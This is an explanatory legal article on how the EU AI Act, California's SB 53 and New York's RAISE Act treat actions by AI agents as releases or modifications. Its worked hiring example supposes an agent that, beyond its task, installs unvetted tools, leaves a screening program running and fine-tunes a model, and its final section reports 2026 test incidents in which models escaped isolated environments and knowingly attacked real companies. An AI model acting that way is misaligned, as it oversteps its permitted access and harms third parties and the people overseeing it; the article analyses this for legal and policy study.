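# When an AI agent's action counts as a new deployment in law

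## AI agents, assurance and the events that trigger legal duties

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools. A tool is any program, service or data source that the agent can call, such as a browser, a database or a payment interface. A company that sells an agent in the European Union takes on duties under safety law. Most of these duties begin at a trigger, which is either the first supply of the product or a later change to it. Agents fit this scheme awkwardly because a running agent can pick up a tool that its maker never tested, pass work to another company's model or start further agents, all without anyone selling, buying or updating anything. Whether such an action counts as a new deployment in law is largely unsettled.

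The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the fullest set of rules. It bans some uses of AI and treats many others as products that someone must check before supplying, much as older laws treat lifts or medical devices.

### How an agent runs

Nearly every current agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot change anything outside the conversation on its own, so the agent's developer connects it to ordinary software that can. The software gives the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model produces either an answer or a tool request, which names the tool and the values to pass to it. If the model requests a tool, the software calls it, adds the result to the text and returns the longer text to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, or until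 a person or a preset limit stops it.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) list five features that set agents apart: they break a goal into smaller tasks, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change their surroundings, and adjust their plan based on the results. Nannini and colleagues regard tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model alone.

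Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside software. Under its specification, the agent's software asks a server what tools it offers, and the server returns a list with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model can then select and call tools automatically, and the list may change over time. The specification states that a person "should" be able to refuse a call, but it reserves "must" for strict requirements, so the safeguard depends on each developer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed thirty widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that twenty supported MCP. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing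 MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

A tool registry is a catalogue for looking up tools to install. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2025) opened a public one, the MCP Registry, as a preview in September 2025. Publishers supply information about their own tools, and the maintainers remove spam, malicious code and impostors after members of the community flag them. Under the registry's moderation policy, users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". A listing is therefore very little evidence that anybody tested the tool. Companies can build private registries with stricter criteria on top of the public one.

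In most agents, memory is stored text, such as notes from earlier tasks, a user's preferences and saved documents. The software feeds relevant pieces back to the model at later steps. This does not change the model, but the same request may lead to different actions in March and in June because the stored text differs. Fine-tuning produces a different model, because it continues training on new examples and alters the numerical weights that determine the model's output.

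An agent can also call a second model in the way it calls any other tool, by sending text and getting text back. If the second model receives its own instructions and tools and a stretch of work to do alone, the result is a subagent, an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. The two need not share a model. Nine of the thirty agents in the index let customers choose among models from several companies, and six support a protocol for exchanges between agents. Staufer and colleagues also found six business platforms whose agents can start work on an event, such as a new email or a change in a database, and finish it with no person involved. (They add that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation, with no claim about intentions. The same goes for every agent described below.)

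### Assurance and the dated product

Assurance is evidence from testing and review that a system is safe enough for stated uses under stated conditions. The evidence applies only to those uses and conditions. For example, if one design of electric drill was tested on wood and masonry with the guard in place, the results don't show whether a drill of that design is safe after its owner fits a home-made blade.

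European product law rests on this idea. Before first supplying a product, the manufacturer describes what it is and what it is for, checks it against the legal requirements and declares that it conforms. The date of supply helps determine which rules apply and who is responsible for the product. The description identifies what was tested, and an inspector can later compare the product with the file. The AI Act follows the same approach, so Nannini and colleagues refer readers to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general handbook on product rules, for the meaning of terms such as "placing on the market".

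The Act places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems, which it defines by their use or their role in a regulated product. Before release, these systems need a conformity assessment, which checks them against requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among others. The provider must also state the system's accuracy levels in the instructions for use. These levels are meaningful only if the reader knows which system produced them and on which task.

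The description has to cover more for an agent than for a drill, because what an agent does depends on its model, tools, data and permissions, and on the conditions it works in. The assessed envelope is the set of these that an assessment covered. Test results apply more or less directly within that envelope, but someone has to argue that they still apply outside it.

Developers publish little assurance about their agents, even for the versions they shipped. Staufer and colleagues found safety documents about the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the thirty products. They found no internal safety results for twenty-five and no information about outside testing for twenty-three. They worked from public material and correspondence, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so some companies may have tested more than they disclosed. Among business platforms,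 "safety" mostly meant certificates for data security and compliance, which don't show how an agent behaves once it has a new tool.

### Agents, providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help pages for companies, says that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions suffice. The Act defines an "AI system", in short, as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. A "general-purpose AI model" is a model that can do many different tasks and become part of many systems. An agent typically contains such a model and, because it usually has some kind of interface, also counts as a system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

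One agent can therefore involve two legal objects with different owners. The model falls under the rules for general-purpose models, while the agent built around it falls under the rules for systems, which vary greatly with the task. Nannini and colleagues point out that the same architecture is subject to the full set of high-risk duties when it screens CVs but only to transparency duties when it summarises meeting notes.

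Duties depend on roles. The provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. One firm can be both. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt observe in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that independent toolmakers are usually neither, and the Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from them. The line between provider and deployer is also unclear. Staufer and colleagues describe the typical business agent as a joint product: the platform company cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use it, and the customer cannot inspect the model.

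The Act takes effect in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these main dates:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
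| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the two high-risk dates when it postponed these duties. Its recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies to supervise assessments. The standards matter because if a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply. In early 2026, most were still working drafts.

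Under the same regulation, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly. Whether those duties apply to an agent already on sale may therefore depend on how much it has changed. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### What "new deployment" runs together

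Engineers speak of a new deployment whenever a fresh version goes live. In law the phrase covers three questions.

- Has anyone released something? Under the AI Act this means placing a system on the market or putting it into service: roughly, its first supply, or its supply for first use.
- Has an assessed system changed so much that someone must assess it again? The Act's term is substantial modification, which in outline is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose.
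- Has someone new become responsible? A deployer or other third party can take over the provider's duties, for instance by putting its own name on a high-risk system.

An event can change who the provider is, require a new assessment or count as a release, without doing all three. A retailer that puts its own brand on another firm's high-risk system becomes the provider, even though the code is the same. A provider that retrains its own product may owe a new assessment, even though everyone's role stays the same. A company that writes a program and uses it in its own offices may have released something, even though there is no earlier assessment to compare it with. Anyone who asks only whether there was "a new deployment" will tend to check for one of these effects and assume the rest.

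Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that one can draw a boundary around a system at deployment, that the system's risks stay reasonably stable from then on, and that responsibility divides among clearly separate roles. They argue that agents strain these assumptions because the risk depends on tools, permissions and surroundings that keep changing after release. This describes the Act's main approach fairly but is slightly unfair to the rest of it. The legal definition of an AI system allows for adaptiveness after deployment, and Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously. Nannini and colleagues think the framework already addresses the particular risks of agents in principle. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that agents fall within the Act's scope, but object that its mechanisms fit them badly.

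California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act use a different trigger, tying their heavier duties to developers, in practice large ones. Regulators then have less need to classify each system by its use, but those duties may not cover a capable agent from a small company.

If the law set the threshold so low that every unfamiliar tool call required a new assessment, agents could not complete ordinary tasks. But if nothing an agent does while running could trigger an assessment, a provider could keep relying on tests of a system that no longer resembles the one in use.

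### The example: filling a warehouse vacancy

A software company sells a general office agent in the EU. It built the agent on another developer's general-purpose model, and its documentation lists the tools it tested. A logistics firm licenses the agent for its staff. At the outset, the software company is the provider of the system, the model developer is the provider of the model, and the logistics firm is the deployer. Suppose the agent first went on sale after 2 December 2027, so the rule for older systems does not apply.

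A manager at the logistics firm asks the agent to fill a vacancy in the warehouse. The agent then does the following:

1. It opens the list of applicants with a spreadsheet tool that appears in the software company's documentation.
2. It needs to read scanned forklift licences, finds no listed tool for the job, and installs an unlisted one from a public registry.
3. It sends the applicants' CVs to a model run by another company and gets back a ranking.
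4. It starts three subagents, to check references, draft letters and arrange interviews. One of them runs on a different model from the main agent.
5. It writes a screening program that calls a model to sort new applications, and leaves the program running every night on a schedule.
6. It fine-tunes a small open model, one whose weights anyone may download, on the firm's past hiring decisions, so that the model's output will follow the pattern of those decisions.

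The manager asked for a recruit and sees a shortlist. Nobody at the software company knows that the licence-reading tool exists, and the tool's publisher has no contract with either firm. The subagents stop when their work is done, but the screening program and the fine-tuned model remain on the logistics firm's computers after the vacancy is filled. The program keeps sorting applications until its schedule ends.

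## When the law says an AI system or model has been released

The AI Act defines two kinds of release, placing on the market and putting into service. Neither definition mentions starting, copying or running software, so whether any of the hiring agent's six steps counts as a release depends on how broadly a few ordinary words are interpreted, especially "supply" and "use".

### Supply, first use and own use

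The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, defines placing on the market (point 9) as "the first making available of an AI system or a general-purpose AI model" in the Union. Making available (point 10) means supplying either one as part of a business, paid or free, so that others can distribute or use it in the Union. A company puts an AI system into service (point 11) by supplying it "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use" in the Union for the system's intended purpose.

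The Act does not define "supply". Under the Blue Guide, making a product available requires an offer or agreement between at least two people or companies concerning ownership, possession or some other right in a product that has already been manufactured. A sale, loan, lease or gift qualifies, even if nothing physical changes hands. The software company's licence to the logistics firm easily meets this requirement.

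Only the first supply of a product counts as placing it on the market; later sales down the chain count as making it available. The product must meet the requirements that apply on the date of that first supply, as the European Commission explains to makers of energy-using products.

"Putting into service" covers products that reach a user without passing through a market. Under the Blue Guide, this happens when the end user first uses the product, including when an employee first uses something the employer provides. Under the AI Act, it happens when the system is supplied for that first use, which is normally a little earlier. When a firm builds a system for itself, there is no handover to observe, so the first use is the only event anyone can date.

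A manufacturer that builds a machine for its own factory does not place it on the market, so it has no obligations under a product law unless that law also covers own use. Point 11 covers own use for AI systems but not for models. A company that builds a hiring system and uses it only internally can therefore still be the provider of that system, but it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if it places the model on the market.

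An AI system's intended purpose is the use that its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers and deployers must be people, companies, public authorities or other bodies. An agent is none of these, so if its action amounts to a release, the release has to be attributed to one of them.

### Counting copies of a program

According to the Blue Guide, placing on the market applies to each individual product, not to a type of product. DG GROW (2024), the Commission department in charge of product rules, adds in its training slides that each product can be placed on the market only once. A manufacturer that sells a thousand identical drills has placed a thousand products on the market. If the rules change after the first five hundred are sold, the other five hundred must meet the new rules, even though the design is the same.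 Hiring out the same drill repeatedly does not place it on the market again each time.

Software has no production line, so it is less obvious what the individual item is. Lawyers and programmers have argued about this mainly in relation to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of software and connected devices. In the mailing-list thread *Placing software on the market*, one contributor argued that each download is an individual product, because manufacturers must keep their documentation for ten years after placing a product on the market. If "product" meant the type, the contributor reasoned, a company that sold one program for twelve years would owe no documentation for the last two, which makes no sense. OSADL (2025), an association for open-source software in industry, notes that people read "product" both as the type and as the individual item, and that the Commission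 follows the Blue Guide.

The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) keeps the rule that every copy is an individual product but removes most of its effect. When a manufacturer first offers a finished version, it places "a virtually infinite number of copies" on the market. In the draft's example, a company first offers version 1.0.0 on 1 January 2028, and a customer who buys a copy on 15 January receives a product that has been on the market since 1 January. A minor update, version 1.0.1, keeps the 1 January date unless it amounts to a substantial modification.

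The Commission adopted the final guidance in July 2026. As Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises it, later downloads of the same version make the product available without placing it on the market again. Variants that differ in their components, configurations or enabled functions are distinct products.

None of this is binding under the AI Act. The draft explicitly does not apply to other EU laws, and the infinite-copies rule covers only standalone software that a company supplies digitally. But the two Acts define "placing on the market" in nearly the same words and belong to the same family of product laws, so a court or regulator could easily apply the same reasoning to the AI Act.

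On the Commission's approach, a software company places every copy of a version on the market when it first offers that version, including copies that a logistics firm's computers create a year later. An agent that only starts another copy of itself therefore does not release a new product. If every copy were a new product with its own release date, an agent that started three hundred subagents in a day would produce three hundred products.

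The rule on variants is harder to apply. One of the hiring agent's subagents runs on a different model, and all three have their own instructions and tools. These differences in components and configuration might make each subagent a distinct product. However, the guidance concerns variants that a manufacturer offers, and nobody offered these subagents to anyone; the agent assembled them itself. Even if they are different products from the one the firm licensed, the law still requires someone to have supplied them or put them into service.

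### Starting a subagent

The argument that starting a subagent is a release tracks the definition of putting into service:

1. The subagent is an AI system.
2. Starting it supplies that system.
3. The supply goes directly to a deployer.
4. It is for first use, because this subagent has never run before.
5. It is for an intended purpose, because the main agent assigns a task, such as checking references.
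6. So every start puts an AI system into service. Somebody is its provider, and if the task is high-risk, somebody should have carried out a conformity assessment first.

We can accept the first premise for now. The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a model with its own instructions and tools, although whether the subagent is its own system or part of a larger one is a separate question.

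The second premise is the weakest. A supply in the Blue Guide's sense needs two parties, and here the logistics firm is the only one, running software it already licensed. If the subagents run on the software company's servers and each one adds to the bill, there are two parties, but the firm is using a service it already has. The Blue Guide is only guidance, and its two-party test applies to "making available". A court could therefore read "supply" in point 11 more broadly, though it would have to explain what the word adds to "use".

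The third premise fails if the recipient is the main agent, because an agent cannot be a deployer. The logistics firm can be a deployer, but it has been one since it took out the licence.

Whether the start is a first use depends on whether one counts processes or programs. The process is new, but the firm has used the program before. If each process counts, a conformity assessment may fall due several hundred times a day, each time before software that runs for ninety seconds. That result is absurd, which does not by itself refute the reading, but the Act's definitions never mention processes or sessions, so the text does not require it.

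The fifth premise rests on a confusion between an instruction and a legal purpose. The intended purpose comes from the provider's documents, and text that one agent passes to another is not one of those documents. If the software company's documents do describe subagents that check references, the premise is true, but the subagents are part of what the company has already released.

A defender of the argument can instead rely on own use, which needs no second party. The logistics firm would then be both provider and user of each subagent. But a provider has to develop a system or have it developed. When the firm's agent starts a subagent through a built-in function of the licensed product, it is using that product, and it would be odd to call this development. Step 4 is therefore not a release, at least where the product has this function built in.

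An agent's action does sometimes lead a vendor to supply an AI system or model. In step 3, the hiring agent sends CVs to another company's model, which may create a new customer relationship if the logistics firm had no account there. An agent might also subscribe to another vendor's agent. In both cases the vendor supplies the logistics firm, but normally with a product that the vendor had placed on the market long before, and the vendor remains the provider. The same applies to the tool that the agent installs in step 2, if the tool is an AI system and its publisher offers it in the course of a business.

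### The screening program left running

Step 5 is different because it creates a new screening program, which calls a model every night whether or not the agent is running. The model infers a ranking from what applicants submit, so the program very probably meets the definition of an AI system. Recruitment is among the Act's high-risk uses, so if the logistics firm is the provider, it had to complete a conformity assessment before the first nightly run.

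If a person had built the nightly program, the legal position would be fairly clear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a tool on it to filter CVs and return a ranked shortlist. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE bases this conclusion on the Act's rule on changing a system's purpose, whereas a program built from scratch for the firm's own use comes under point 11 directly. The legal position is less clear in another of the paper's cases, where HR staff rank candidates by hand and use a general assistant to summarise CVs. The nightly program is much closer to the ranking tool, except that nobody at the firm decided to build it.

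CERRE considers a similar case, in which an agent drifts into high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. It concludes that the Act's rule on changes of purpose is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from a deployment decision. It asks for guidance but does not say who should be responsible.

A lawyer for the logistics firm would argue, first, that the words "develops" and "has developed" suggest a project that somebody undertakes or commissions, and the manager only asked for a recruit. Second, a provider also puts a system into service "under its own name or trademark", and a nameless script on a server has neither. Third, the system has no intended purpose, because there are no instructions, sales materials or technical documents to find one in.

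The last two points would exempt too many systems, because in-house programs often have no brand and little documentation. If that were enough to escape the Act, the words "own use" would cover only firms that name and document their tools, and a firm could avoid its duties by writing nothing down. Where documents are missing, the Blue Guide lets intended use be inferred from "the ordinary use as determined by the design and construction of the product". A program that fetches applications, uses a model to rank them and saves the result has an obvious ordinary use. The AI Act's own definition has no such fallback, so a court would have to read it in.

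The point about development is more serious. Companies always act through something, usually employees. Suppose a clerk writes a spreadsheet macro that ranks applicants and tells nobody, and the firm chooses whom to interview from the macro's list. Few would deny that the firm is using a system it made for itself. The agent's case is similar in that it worked on the firm's computers, with the firm's permissions, on a task from one of its managers. But the law has long had rules for treating an employee's acts as the employer's, and it has no settled rules of this kind for agents. The clerk also meant to build a screening tool, and it is less clear that the agent did.

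The software company is probably not the provider, even though it developed the agent that wrote the program. It never offered the program to anyone, does not know that it exists and has no control over the schedule. If a company became the provider of everything its product writes, every vendor of a coding assistant would be the provider of its customers' software, which cannot be right as a general rule. A vendor that advertises its agent as a way to build screening tools, however, would find it harder to argue that it is not the provider.

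The logistics firm probably becomes the provider. The definitions do not mention whether a human made the decision, and the applicants face the same system either way. The case against the firm becomes much stronger once somebody there learns that the program is running and leaves it on, because from then on a person has chosen to use it. Before that, the text supports either answer, and the Commission's preliminary guidance on agents does not address the point. The Act's exemption for research and testing before release does not cover the firm, since the program sorts real applicants for a real job.

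Point 11 refers to first use and sets no minimum duration, so a script that ranked the applicants once and then deleted itself would raise the same question as the program that keeps running. In practice, permanence matters a great deal, because an inspector can find a scheduled program and read it to see what it does, while a deleted script leaves at most a line in a log.

### The fine-tuned model

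In step 6 the agent trains a small open model further on the firm's past hiring decisions. The rules on general-purpose models determine whether this creates a new model with a new provider.

Suppose the open model has 8 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (short words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations in total. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, so this model qualifies even though it is small by current standards.

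The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), such a company may become the provider of a separate model if its modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to make the original.

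| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold for a modifier | one third of the original | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The agent's fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion parameters × 5 million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

A logistics firm might plausibly have 2,500 old applications on file, which would come to five million tokens at 2,000 tokens each. Fine-tuning on them is a million times below the threshold, so the firm would need 2.5 billion applications to reach it. Even if the agent repeated the fine-tuning every night for a year and a regulator added up all the runs, the total would still be more than 2,500 times too small.

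The Commission deliberately set a high threshold. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses adapt existing models rather than build their own, and should not have to take on all of a provider's duties because of a small change. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its modification.

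It is less clear whether a modification below the threshold can count as significant. Technology's Legal Edge describes a case-by-case test with a presumption attached, which would allow a regulator to treat a modification that uses little compute as significant if, for instance, it removed a model's safety training. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The difference hardly matters for the hiring agent, because training a model to imitate one firm's recruitment decisions makes it less general and would not plausibly increase systemic risk.

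A second reason why step 6 creates no new model provider is that point 11 leaves models out, so keeping the fine-tuned model on the firm's own computers does not put it into service as a model. The Act blurs this a little. CERRE points to Recital 97, which exempts a company's own model from the model duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the model poses no systemic risk, and the use does not affect people's rights. A model that helps decide who gets a job fails the last condition, so the firm could not have relied on the exemption if its fine-tuning had been a million times larger.

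So the agent has not released a new general-purpose model, but this conclusion doesn't cover the system in which somebody uses the model. If the nightly program switches to the fine-tuned model, it will screen applicants by reproducing the firm's past decisions, including any prejudice in them. The question from step 5 then arises again, with more at stake.

### What the compute threshold leaves out

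Training compute measures the computation used to adjust a model's weights. Connecting a model to a payment interface adds no training compute, nor does giving it new instructions, a longer memory or a program that lets it start subagents. Engineers call this surrounding software scaffolding. Without further training, it can turn a model that drafts letters into an agent that sends them. Running a subagent uses computing power, sometimes a great deal, but this is spent on running the model rather than training it. The first five steps of the hiring example therefore add no training compute.

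CERRE's proposal for guidance on high-risk systems lists changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, separately from changes around it, including external tools, new data sources, agent scaffolding and revised instructions "that unlock new capabilities". The one-third rule was not meant to cover the second group. It determines who must document a model. A number that companies can estimate in advance has advantages for that purpose, but a low number does not mean that little has changed.

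The threshold also applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original provider does to its model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it takes. A developer can therefore retrain its model heavily and release the result without creating a new model in law. To compensate, the Commission requires the provider to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, to keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's life. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

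The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains what "continuous" means for those larger models. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Code as voluntary guidance on meeting the Act's duties for model providers. A developer that signs its safety chapter gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which sets out the risks and explains why they are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think this justification no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power at run time, material changes in how people use the model or build it into systems, and serious incidents. If the developer makes the change, it has to finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. It also updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

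This is a much better trigger for agents, because it depends on whether the reasons for calling the model safe still apply. But it applies to the model and its developer. One logistics firm's licence-reading tool will not change a developer's view of a model that millions of people use, and the developer will probably never hear of it. If thousands of firms connected the same model to the same risky tool, the developer might have to change the report, but each firm's own system would continue to run under whatever assessment it already had. The open model in step 6, trained with 7.2 × 10²³ operations, is too small for the presumption of systemic risk.

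### Deployment in California and New York

The two American laws on frontier models, the general models trained with the most computation, use the word "deploy". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the act, deploying a model means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving an outsider access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count.

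The statute requires a third party, much as the Blue Guide requires supply between two parties, and it does not count own use as deployment. A company that builds a frontier model and runs agents on it only in its own offices has therefore not deployed it, although the statute addresses risks from internal use separately. An agent that starts a subagent for the same customer gives no third party anything new.

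SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The statute does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could choose a test that counts new tools or greater autonomy, or one that its own updates rarely meet. Outsiders can at least read the test and compare it with what the developer does.

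New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's scheme closely, so the two states now impose much the same requirements on the same few companies.

Neither law covers the logistics firm. Its fine-tuned model is less than a hundredth of the size at which either law begins to apply, and neither law sets duties for a company merely because its agent sorts job applications. If the general office agent runs on a frontier model, the developer deployed that model when it first made it available to customers, and would have to report again only after substantially changing the model. None of the unlisted tool, the subagents and the nightly program counts as such a change.

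## Testing and internal use: agents that act outside before release

In 2026, AI agents taking security tests broke into the computers of several real companies. Some of the models behind these agents had no customers, and at least one was never going to have any. If duties under the AI Act begin at release, the developers may have owed none for what those models did.

### The exemption for research and testing

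Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the AI Act until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. While they test, developers must still follow other EU law, such as data protection law. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

A second exclusion applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the definition in Article 3(63), which leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A prototype that its developer only studies is therefore not legally a general-purpose AI model, however capable it is.

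The Act defines testing in real-world conditions quite narrowly. It means testing an AI system temporarily, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems test them with outsiders before release. The provider needs a testing plan approved by the national supervisory authority and must normally finish within six months, which can be extended once by another six. The people involved must give informed consent, and someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If the provider meets all the conditions, the test does not count as a release. CERRE finds no equivalent route for general-purpose models or for systems that are not high-risk. For those, a test with outsiders either counts as exempt research or may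 trigger the Act's duties, and no authority can approve it in advance.

If the software company had tested its office agent before release on an invented vacancy with invented applicants, the test would have been exempt. A trial at the logistics firm with real applicants would have been real-world testing, at least if the software company meant the agent for recruitment, and the software company would have needed an approved plan and the applicants' consent. A test with invented applicants is harder to classify if the agent emails a reference request to a real company that happens to share its name with an invented one. The test is a simulation, but a real person receives the email and may answer it.

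*EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* draws a similar line for hospitals. Technical checks of a medical system may count as development if they are unrelated to its clinical purpose, while use closer to that purpose may count as real-world testing. The article also lists ways to exploit the unclear boundary, such as feeding live data into a simulated environment or splitting a model across several systems.

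### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also put an unreleased model to work in its own offices. Recital 97 covers this case, and different sentences of it support different answers. (Recitals explain a law and guide its interpretation, but cannot create duties that the articles lack.)

If a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. There is an exception for models used for internal processes that are not essential to anything supplied to others and do not affect anyone's rights, but it did not apply to the fine-tuned model in step 6. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it also says the definition does not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release.

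Suppose a developer's staff use an unreleased frontier model every day as an agent to write the company's software. The agent is arguably a system in service for the developer's own use, so the model inside it counts as placed on the market. The exemption for internal processes probably does not apply if the software goes into the company's products, and it never applies if the model poses systemic risk. The word "solely" also matters, because a model that researchers study and engineers also use for ordinary work is no longer only a research model.

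The recital is unclear about whether the duties apply when a developer only evaluates the model. Its sentence on systemic risk suggests that they do. But if a research prototype is not a general-purpose model, it cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the duties would not apply. This second reading fits the wording of Article 3(63) better, and an article outranks a recital.

### The testing incidents of 2026

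On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test how well they could attack computer systems. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models found a way onto the internet, entered Hugging Face's live systems and used four accounts on other services. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and a more capable prototype. OpenAI said the prototype was for internal use only and never meant for public release, and deactivated it after the incident.

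METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had made contact with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, because many had tasks that could not be solved as set. OpenAI's first statement had said that they were trying to get the test's solutions. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. The totals are estimates, because METR relied heavily on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

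The disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a model entered the systems of a real organisation, and that three organisations were affected in total. The runs took place in test environments from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

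The three models involved reacted differently to signs that the target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, decided the target was not real, and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic attributes the incidents more to faulty test environments than to the models, but concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it should have.

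Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports a similar case at Google in May. Gemini entered the systems of three companies it mistook for authorised targets, and stopped when it determined they were real. Irregular, which also ran these tests, said someone had mistakenly given a fictional company a name that matched a real internet address. Google reported no damage and did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not give it.

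### Whether the duties begin before release

The European Commission holds that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk begins well before a model's release and lasts throughout its life. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a model's life runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, ends long before anyone can buy the model. The law firm Freshfields traces the Commission's view to Recitals 114 and 115, which call for risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle.

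At least one duty in the AI Act makes little sense unless it can begin before release, because it applies partly to what a provider expects. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk or when the provider expects it to. A developer usually knows before training ends how much computing power it will use, so it can form that expectation before release.

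Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how far the Commission's powers extend to models still in testing. Gori calls the Act "product legislation", built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. Much in the Act's text supports this objection. A provider of a general-purpose model is someone who places it on the market, so a developer that never releases a model never becomes its provider, and the lifecycle duties apply to no one. Article 2(8) and the exclusion in Article 3(63) lead to the same result.

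The two positions can be partly reconciled if the lifecycle duties bind only developers who eventually release the model, but then cover everything from pre-training onwards. A developer that plans to sell a model would have to assess its risks during testing, because it would have to account for the testing period later. This reading fits the definition of a provider and still gives the word "lifecycle" some meaning.

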